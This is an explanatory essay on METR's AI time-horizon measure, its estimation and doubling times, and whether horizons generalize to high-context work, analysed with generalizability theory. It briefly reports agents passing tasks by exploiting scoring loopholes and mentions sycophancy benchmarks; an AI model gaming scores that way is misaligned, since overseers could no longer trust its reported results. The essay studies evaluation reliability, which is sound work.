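# Do AI time horizons generalize to high-context real-world work?

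## What is a time horizon, and how is it estimated?

A time horizon measures how capable an AI agent is by how long tasks take people. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. An agent with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The 50% success rate is a convention, and researchers also report horizons for an 80% rate. A horizon given without a rate is a 50% horizon.

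The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, largely to judge how dangerous they might become. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced it to address a problem with tracking progress through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it. It is then replaced by a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The time a person needs to complete a task provides a common scale, whether the task takes three seconds or thirty hours.

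It is less obvious that time belongs on that axis. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, discussed this on episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that most people need a couple of minutes to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, and that someone trained in calculus may need about as long to solve an easy differential equation. Measured by time, the two tasks are equally hard. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Other benchmarks already measure how few people can do a task, and models did very well on some of those while still struggling with tasks such as booking a flight. Timing only people with the relevant training should give a measure closer to the number of actions a task requires, though Rein called this interpretation speculative.

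### The tasks and the people who set the clock

Researchers estimate time horizons from a set of tasks called a task suite. The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, an existing METR collection of software problems, supplied 97 tasks, which range from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied 7 hard problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which are single steps in a software developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds.

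One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In just under an hour, a person can work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. Without the three-second questions, GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have failed every task, and a model that fails every task has no measurable horizon.

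Almost all of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Rein gave three reasons for this on the AXRP podcast: METR's worst scenarios involve those fields, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can check the answers. Every task in the suite is scored automatically.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals, called baseliners, and timed them. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended highly ranked universities. METR wanted people who would plausibly do such tasks for a living, since times from randomly chosen people would mean very little. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 HCAST tasks, they had no timings and relied on researchers' estimates.

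A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one baseliner finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, where the ordinary average would be 75. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Failed attempts drop out of this calculation, and there were many of them: of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. As Rein acknowledged, a failure by a qualified person is also evidence that a task is hard, but using that evidence properly would take more attempts per task than METR had. (The RE-Bench tasks work differently. People get a fixed eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of those who spent between seven and nine.)

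### From success rates to a horizon

Next, the agents attempt the tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and scored every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, they used the baseliners' target score as the pass threshold. METR has more recently used six runs per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring method without doing the task, and rescore them.

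Agents pass most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. To turn that pattern into one number, the researchers fit a curve that relates the chance of success to human time. The formula is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds of success = β(ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, or how fast the agent's log-odds of success fall as the logarithm of t rises. Logistic regression finds the h and β that best fit the agent's passes and fails. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, and log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of success.

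Suppose an agent succeeds in six of every seven attempts at 15-minute tasks and one of every seven at 16-hour tasks. The odds of success are 6 to 1 and 1 to 6, so the log-odds fall from 1.79 to −1.79, a drop of 3.58. Sixteen hours is 64 times as long as 15 minutes, and the natural logarithm of 64 is 4.16. The slope is therefore 3.58 divided by 4.16, or 0.86. The log-odds reach zero halfway between the two task lengths on the logarithmic scale, at eight times 15 minutes, so the 50% horizon is two hours.

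At the 80% horizon, the agent's odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by the slope gives 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. So the agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, one-fifth of its 50% horizon.

The slope in this example is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86 in the formula. (Their range for individual models, four to six times shorter, corresponds to slopes between 1.0 and 0.77.) With a slope of 0.86, success falls fairly gradually as tasks get longer. An agent still succeeds about 36% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and about 12% of the time on tasks ten times as long. Success rises just as gradually as tasks get shorter. If the formula held exactly, the 99% horizon would be some 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or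 about half a minute for the two-hour agent. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate.

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so its chance of success on a particular task may be far from the 50% average for tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it had estimated at two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

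Such differences arise because the method uses human time to measure difficulty. It borrows from item response theory, which is used in psychological testing to estimate test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together from the answers. Kwa and colleagues still estimate each model's ability from its results, but they base a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans. This works well on average, with the logarithm of human time accounting for roughly 80% of the variation in models' success rates.

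The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount, at every task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption by fitting a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

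### From horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time is the calendar time in which the time horizon of the best available agents doubles. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues plotted the natural logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares. A straight line on this plot represents steady exponential growth, because each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69, to the logarithm. The line's slope is the growth in the logarithm per day, so dividing 0.69 by the slope gives the doubling time in days.

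In the 2025 paper, the estimated doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is about 3,300 times as long, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years.

To estimate the margin of error, Kwa and colleagues recomputed the result 10,000 times on resampled data, each time randomly drawing task families (groups of related tasks), then tasks within those families, then individual runs. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days. The intervals for individual models' horizons are proportionally far wider, and the errors tend to go in the same direction for all models because a draw of easy tasks raises every model's horizon at once. This doesn't change the growth rate much,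 which is why the researchers trusted it more than any one model's horizon.

The doubling time for 80% horizons was 204 days, practically the same as for 50% horizons. This is expected from the formula if β stays roughly constant from one model to the next, because the 80% horizon is then always about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and both grow at the same rate.

### Newer suites and current horizons

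The 207-day doubling time is now out of date. In the original paper, o3 was already above the long-run trend line, and later models are even further above it.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 revision of the suite, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. People had completed timed attempts at only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days under both suites, partly because METR carried over the old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, the new suite gives a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 under the old one. METR attributes the difference mainly to the changed mix of tasks. From 2024 onward, the doubling time is 89 days. The original plot showed a doubling time of seven months, and the "every four months" that news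 coverage often attributes to it matches the revised suite's post-2023 figure.

Even the larger suite soon became too easy. In early March 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the number literally, because the model had nearly exhausted the benchmark. The interval is so wide because the horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate falls to 50%, and only failures on long tasks can show where that happens. When an agent passes almost every task, there are few such failures and the horizon has to be extrapolated. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it had then.

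Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The current figures come from press coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

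| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
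| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – | Faisal |

The rows come from different suites, so small gaps between them mean little. For example, o3's horizon was 110 minutes in the original paper and 121 in the revised suite. But if a work week is 40 hours, horizons grew roughly eightfold between Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and the models of November 2026. That is three doublings in about a year, roughly consistent with the reported doubling time of 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a leading horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

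Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. A 207-day doubling time multiplies horizons by 3.4 in a year, a 131-day one by about 7, and a 3.6-month one by about 10. Extrapolating the older trend, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

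### What the number does not mean

Time horizons, now measured in days, express the difficulty of a task as the time a person needs to do it, not the time the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would instead count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

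The horizon also does not measure how much of a job an agent could take over, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that agents can do everything a person does in a working day. Horizons depend on the type of work, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Agents also fail half of their attempts at tasks of the horizon length, and an employer may have little use for a worker who fails that often.

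Two further reasons concern how real work differs from test tasks, even within software. The first is messiness, Kwa and colleagues' term for features that are common in real work and rare in benchmarks, such as unclear goals, weak feedback and an environment that changes during the work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with precise instructions and a score that a program can compute. Most jobs, by contrast, involve dealing with other people, and their results are often hard to score automatically.

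The other is context, meaning knowledge of a codebase, organisation or project that the task instructions don't contain. METR's baseliners generally got the same instructions as the agents and had no prior familiarity with the tasks. METR cautions that its human times are probably longer than professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs, since an insider can be several times faster than a capable stranger. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context. An engineer who has spent three years on a project might do much more in that time, drawing on past conversations, unwritten habits and a memory of where things are in the code. METR observes that most real-world work relies on such knowledge.

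## What would it take for a time horizon to generalize?

A time horizon measured on self-contained tasks may not hold for work that relies on context. This is a new case of an old problem in educational testing. When a student writes an essay on one topic and one teacher grades it, the school wants to know how well the student writes, but the grade also depends on the topic and on how strict the teacher is. Generalizability theory, or G theory, is the branch of measurement theory that deals with this problem. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook *Generalizability Theory* is its fullest later treatment.

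Earlier test theory divided a score into a true score and a single random error. Cronbach and colleagues divided the error by source and replaced the true score with the universe score, the average a person would get over every condition to which the tester wants the score to apply. Those conditions make up the universe of generalization. Someone who wants to know how well a student writes on any subject needs a wider universe than someone who cares only about lab reports, so the same grade can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for the other.

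### Splitting a score into parts

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), a teaching module that predates the textbook, works through an invented writing test. The people who take the test are the objects of measurement. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, and this test has two, the essay prompt and the rater. In a trial, every rater grades every person's answer to every prompt. The investigator can then split the variation in grades into variance components, one for each source.

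| Source of variation | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | Some people write better than others |
| Prompt | 0.06 | Some prompts are harder for everyone |
| Rater | 0.02 | Some raters are stricter with everyone |
| Person × prompt | 0.15 | Different prompts suit different people |
| Person × rater | 0.04 | Raters disagree about who writes better |
| Prompt × rater | 0.00 | Some raters are stricter on certain prompts |
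| Remainder | 0.12 | The three-way interaction and unexplained variation |

These figures are for one essay and one rater. Averaging over several prompts or raters shrinks the components that involve them. With three prompts and two raters, the person × prompt variance falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the person × rater variance from 0.04 to 0.02, and the remainder from 0.12 to 0.02. Together they make up the relative error variance, 0.09, which is the error that changes how people compare with one another. The generalizability coefficient is the share of observed differences that would persist across the universe of generalization:

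generalizability coefficient = object variance ÷ (object variance + relative error variance)

For the writing test, this is 0.25 ÷ 0.34, or 0.74.

Hard prompts and strict raters lower everyone's grade alike, so they don't count as relative error. But they matter when grades are compared with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark. Absolute error includes them, which raises the error variance to 0.12 and lowers the corresponding coefficient to 0.68.

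For time horizons, relative error can change how agents rank, so it could make the claim that one agent has a longer horizon than another wrong. Absolute error also includes anything that makes work harder for all agents by the same amount, so an agent's horizon could be wrong as a figure, such as two hours, even if the ranking is right.

The coefficient also depends on which facets are random and which are fixed. A facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set that the tester cares about, and fixed if the tester cares only about the conditions in the test. If another investigator would always use the same three prompts, the person × prompt variance counts as part of what the test measures rather than as error, and the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. The grades are the same, but as Brennan points out, that investigator can no longer infer anything about how people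 would do on other prompts.

In G theory, researchers use a G study to estimate variance components from data collected under varied conditions. They then use those components in a D (decision) study to predict how precise a new design would be. For the writing test, the D study predicts a coefficient of 0.82 with six prompts and two raters. With three prompts, the coefficient would not exceed 0.83 however many raters were added, because extra raters don't reduce the person × prompt error.

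### The facets of a time horizon

For time horizons, the objects of measurement are agents. Two of the facets, tasks and runs, vary a great deal in METR's data, and METR's confidence intervals account for both. In a March research note, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. METR set aside where the metric applies.

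That question turns mostly on three other facets: the baseliners, the scoring method and the level of context.

| Facet | Conditions in METR's suite | Resampled for the intervals? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 228 tasks in 79 families | Yes |
| Run | Usually six to eight per task | Yes |
| Baseliner | Skilled professionals new to the project | No |
| Scoring method | Automatic | No |
| Context | Little or none | No |

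The baseliners are all the same kind of person in the same position, so the data can't show how outsiders compare with people who know the project, even though individual baseliners differ and several attempted many of the tasks. None of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person either, as METR (2026) noted in a January 2026 list of the method's limitations. It's therefore unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone.

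Agent software is part of the object of measurement if the claim is about a complete agent. But people often attribute time horizons to models alone, as in "GPT-5's time horizon". If they mean that the horizon would be similar with other reasonable software, then the software is a random facet and its interaction with the model is error.

### What a hidden facet conceals

A facet with only one condition in the data is a hidden facet. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". When a writing test has a single prompt, its scores can't separate general writing ability from skill at that prompt. The analysis counts both as general ability, which understates the error and overstates the coefficient.

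To illustrate what this could mean for time horizons, suppose each agent's score is its log-odds of success, averaged over tasks of a given length. In this example, the hypothetical values are 4 for the variance between agents, 0.5 for the agent × context variance, and 0.015 for all the error from sampling tasks and runs.

If every task has the same low level of context, the first two variances, 4 and 0.5, can't be separated and are measured as a single variance of 4.5. The coefficient then appears to be 4.5 ÷ 4.515, or 0.997. But for someone who wants to generalize across levels of context, the 0.5 is error, so the coefficient is 4 ÷ 4.515, or 0.886.

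More tasks of the same kind would reduce only the 0.015 term. Even with infinitely many, the coefficient across contexts would be 4 ÷ 4.5, or 0.889. Dividing the existing tasks between two levels of context would instead halve the agent × context error and raise the coefficient to 0.938, provided the levels were a fair sample of those that matter.

A coefficient of 0.886 is good enough for comparing agents as far apart as GPT-2 and GPT-5, but the coefficient depends on how much the agents differ. If the comparison covers only leading agents, and the variance between them is 0.25 instead of 4, the coefficient across contexts falls to 0.33, while a suite with one level of context would still give a coefficient of 0.98.

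The coefficient also doesn't account for any drop in performance that context causes equally in all agents. If levels of context differ in average difficulty with a variance of 1, the coefficient for ranking agents stays at 0.886, but the one for absolute scores is 0.73.

Brennan warns that neither larger samples nor replication removes the problem. If each correlation between essay raters comes from a single prompt, each one is inflated in the same way, and so is their average. A testing organization therefore can't show that its essay scores are reliable by collecting many high correlations of this kind. Similarly, ten suites of low-context tasks could agree closely on every agent's horizon and still provide no evidence about high-context work.

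Essay-scoring software raises the same issue, because a program that applies one algorithm to every essay acts as a single rater. Testing companies often justify such a program by showing that its scores resemble those of human graders. Brennan considers these comparisons ambiguous at best, because they allow for error from the human graders but not from the program.

The remedy is a G study with at least two conditions of every facet. Even a small supplementary study can help separate the confounded variances. Where no such study exists, Brennan recommends reporting a range. In one of his invented examples, a test has a single automated scorer and one prompt of each of two types. The coefficient the investigator wants is 0.69, but the test's own data can give only 0.60 or 0.81, depending on whether the analyst treats the prompts as random or fixed.

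A full G study of time horizons would have the same agents attempt the same tasks at several levels of context. Both automatic tests and people would judge the results, and both insiders and outsiders would set the human times. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one. The closest is Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, the source of the flexible curve described earlier. It has separate terms for variation between task families and between tasks within a family, and it accounts for how an agent's repeated runs at a task tend to end the same way. It has no terms for baseliners, scoring or context, because these vary too little in METR's data.

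### From log-odds to horizons

Most experiments that vary a condition report success rates, not time horizons. The formula for the horizon provides a way to convert one into the other. An agent's log-odds of success on a task that takes a human time t are β(ln h − ln t), where h is its 50% horizon and β is the slope. Suppose a condition such as an unclear goal lowers the log-odds by an amount δ at every task length:

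log-odds of success = β(ln h − ln t) − δ = β((ln h − δ/β) − ln t)

This is the original formula with ln h − δ/β in place of ln h. The new horizon is therefore:

new horizon = h × exp(−δ/β)

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 45% to 10%. The log-odds fall from −0.20 to −2.20, a drop δ of 2.00. With a slope β of 0.86, δ/β is 2.32, so the horizon is multiplied by exp(−2.32), or about 0.1. A five-hour horizon would shrink to about half an hour.

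The size of the reduction depends heavily on the slope. Slopes for individual models range from 0.77, which would give a 13-fold reduction, to 1.0, which would give a 7-fold reduction. The reduction also depends on the initial success rate. A drop of 35 percentage points shortens the horizon about 5.5-fold if success falls from 67.5% to 32.5%, and about 19-fold if it falls from 95% to 60%.

The fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons is a special case of this conversion, with a δ of ln 4.

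The conversion assumes that δ is the same for short and long tasks, so the slope doesn't change. If the condition hurts performance more on long tasks, the slope becomes steeper, and the success rate at one task length isn't enough to find the new horizon. The conversion also applies only to conditions that affect the agent. Changing the baseliner changes t, the human time, instead. If this multiplies every human time by the same factor, it multiplies the horizon by that factor too.

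The same arithmetic converts the illustrative variances into differences in time horizon. An agent × context variance of 0.5 is a standard deviation of 0.71 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.86, one standard deviation changes an agent's horizon by a factor of about 2.3.

Horizons could fail to generalize even if their doubling time does. If a condition has the same δ for every agent, and the agents have similar slopes, it divides all their horizons by roughly the same number. The trend line moves down but rises as steeply as before. The doubling time changes only if the condition shrinks newer agents' horizons by a larger or smaller factor than older agents' horizons. In G theory, this would be an agent × condition interaction that varies with release date.

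### G-theory studies of AI evaluation

Nobody has done a full G study of time horizons, but several researchers applied generalizability theory to other AI evaluations in 2026. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. For nine of them, covering work such as web browsing, programming and customer service, they estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks complete agents and their underlying models. The reliability coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models when they treated the agent software as a random facet.

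Both sets of coefficients come from the same results. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficients for models by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing on more kinds of work would help much more. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also found that, on every benchmark, scores were substantially less reliable than rankings, which is a problem for reading a horizon as an actual number of hours.

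Their estimates for agent software are imprecise because each of the nine benchmarks had results for only two or three kinds. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) uses a much larger set of results, covering 55 models and 45 kinds of agent software (often called "scaffolds") on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal. The model accounts for 88% of the variance in agents' ability, the software for 8%, and the pairing of the two for 4%. Only the pairing would change the order of models, and its variance is 0.10, against 2.40 for models, so the coefficient for ranking models could reach 0.96 even with a single kind of software. These tasks resemble METR's more than web browsing does, so agent software is probably a minor source of error in comparisons of time horizons.

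The scoring method can matter more. Where no automatic test exists, researchers often have a language model grade the answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine of these judges grade answers from dozens of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 5, for a total of 350,000 judgments. With one judge, the coefficient approaches a ceiling as the number of questions grows:

ceiling = system variance ÷ (system variance + system × judge variance)

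This is the formula that gave 0.889 in the context example, with judges in place of levels of context. The ceiling was 0.600 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and between 0.706 and 0.792 on the other three sets of questions. Three of the nine judges were included only to test how much judges can differ, and one of those three was deliberately weak. With only the six current models as judges, the ceilings rose to between 0.798 and 0.929. There is a ceiling whichever judges the universe includes, but its height depends heavily on which judges those are.

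Anand also found that having the judges choose the better of two answers, instead of grading each one, nearly removed the ceiling, raising it to 0.986. This method was biased too, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. As in the illustration with leading agents, the measurements became much less informative when the systems were close in ability. Among ten leading models, differences between systems made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets.

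A hidden facet also makes margins of error too small. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated evaluations in which the usual 95% intervals ignored differences between judges and between wordings of the instructions. As the number of questions grew, the intervals narrowed and contained the true value less often, because the error they ignored stayed the same size. In two real applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Similarly, a larger suite of low-context tasks would narrow METR's intervals, but they would still not account for the effect of context.

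*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of agent software, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. The coefficient for a single overall safety score was also low, at 0.251, but the 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879. Because that range includes both a useless score and a very good one, the result is weak evidence that safety scores fail to generalize. It mainly shows that four conditions are too few to learn much about a facet. According to the D study, using eight kinds of software and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to only about 0.51.

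Gringras's data also show how an average can hide an interaction. The type of software explained just 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, but one type, which breaks a question into parts for separate copies of the model, had opposite effects on two models. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A study that tested only one of these models, or reported only the average, would have missed this. Context could also affect agents differently, so a study of how it affects horizons needs several agents, preferably from different years.

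### Conditions that nobody has sampled

G theory can't give an estimate of the variance for conditions that nobody has tried. If the agent × context variance in the illustration were 0.05, the coefficient across contexts would be 0.98, and if it were 5, the coefficient would be 0.44. In both cases, a suite with a single level of context would have a coefficient above 0.99, and no analysis of that suite could distinguish the two cases.

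A high coefficient can also reflect a bias that all the conditions share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulates language models that grade short written requests and favour longer ones more than human graders do. With four wordings of the instructions and three models, the coefficient was 0.93 and the grades agreed well with the human ones, so neither measure revealed the bias. Because all the models shared the bias, the analysis counted it as a real difference between the requests.

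Time horizons could have this kind of bias. METR points out that developers can train models on any automatically scored task, and that they train extensively on such tasks. If that training helps agents more with automatically scored tasks than with other work, it raises scores across the whole suite, and the improvement looks like general ability. METR considers this hard to avoid because it would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones developers use for training.

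For these reasons, a time horizon also needs a validity argument. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that testers write out every inference from a person's answers to the final use of the score, with its assumptions, and then judge whether the argument is complete and plausible. Kishore notes that a G study supports only one of these inferences, the generalization from the sampled conditions to others in the same universe.

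For time horizons, the argument must first show that a pass means the agent really did the task. It must then show that the horizon would be similar on other tasks of the same kind, which G theory can test with existing data. Next, it must extend the horizon to high-context work, either unchanged or with a known correction. Finally, it must justify how people use the result. METR warns, for example, that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, partly because the remaining failures may take more human work to fix.

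Most of the doubt is about extending time horizons to high-context work. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for the validity of time horizons begins with whether the tasks represent real ones. The reanalysis assumes that they do and tests only later items on the list, such as how well human time predicts agents' success.

Evidence for this step can come from separate experiments. Any experiment in which the same agents do comparable tasks under two conditions gives an estimate of δ, which can be combined with a slope to calculate a corrected horizon for the condition tested. If the agents come from different years, the experiment also gives some indication of whether the doubling time would change.

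## How much do the estimates depend on which tasks were sampled?

METR's data are enough to test the step of the validity argument that says another set of tasks of the same kind would give similar horizons. With another set, an individual agent's horizon could easily differ by a factor of two. The doubling time is steadier, but it also depends on the tasks, especially when the trend starts in 2023 or later.

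### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR resamples families, tasks and runs using a bootstrap, a method that treats a sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. The same item can be drawn more than once at each level, so a typical resample leaves out more than a third of the 79 families and repeats others. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

Drawing tasks individually, without regard to family, would make the intervals too narrow. A family has between one and 20 tasks, and an agent that solves one of them will probably solve others like it, so 20 related tasks provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. For the same reason, METR divides each task's weight in the fit by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families.

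Much of the error from task sampling affects all agents similarly, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon. If the sampled tasks were unusually easy and this doubled every horizon, GPT-5's horizon would still be 61 times as long as the first GPT-4's, and the doubling time would stay the same.

The errors only partly cancel when models are compared. In its January 2026 list of limitations, METR described the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller" than those for single models. It saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the previous best. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was then 4 hours 49 minutes, but it did not know whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Such errors have little effect on the slope of the long-run trend because the trend covers such a wide range of horizons. For example, it makes little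 difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

The intervals account for other task suites METR might have built in the same way, but nobody has defined exactly which suites those are. METR mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that choosing tasks this way could introduce a bias. GPT-5's interval of about two to eight hours therefore applies only to self-contained, automatically scored software tasks that METR's staff would consider suitable.

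### The January 2026 revision as a natural experiment

A bootstrap can only reuse tasks that are already in the suite, but METR changed the suite itself in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and corrected the instructions, human times or both for another 53. The additions were HCAST tasks that had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that agents could exploit.

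METR published old and new horizons, in minutes, for seven models:

| Model | Old suite | Revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates fall within the old 95% intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose old interval began at 4.0 minutes.

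The direction of the changes matters more than their size. The horizon estimates for both of the oldest models fell and those for all the newer ones rose, so the trend line became steeper. Under the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4, or about four doublings. Under the revised suite it was 59 times as long, or nearly six doublings. This kind of error does not cancel out when models are compared, because GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks that take people a few minutes and GPT-5's on tasks that take hours, so a change in the task mix can push the two estimates in opposite directions.

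Because this line is steeper, the post-2023 doubling time drops from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024, it drops from 109 days on the old suite to 89 on the new one.

METR switched evaluation software at the same time, which could have caused some of the change. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, METR ran three models with both programs, and each model's horizon was almost the same with either one. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the differences. The software change can't explain any of the first GPT-4's 35% drop, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with the old software.

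The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but that doesn't mean the change is ordinary sampling error. As METR points out, the interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites overlap heavily. Of the 228 tasks in the revised suite, 155 were in the old one, and 102 of those were unchanged.

Two suites that share most of their tasks should give closer estimates than two that share none. If the doubling time behaved like a simple average over tasks, this much overlap would roughly halve the typical difference. A change that almost reaches the edge of the interval is therefore larger than chance alone would usually produce. The comparison is imperfect because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Still, METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty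 (in G theory's terms, a slightly different universe), because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

Adding tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, even though the new tasks came from the same collection, had the same kind of automatic scoring and required just as little context. This is a reason to be cautious about generalizing the estimates to other work.

### Few tasks at the long end

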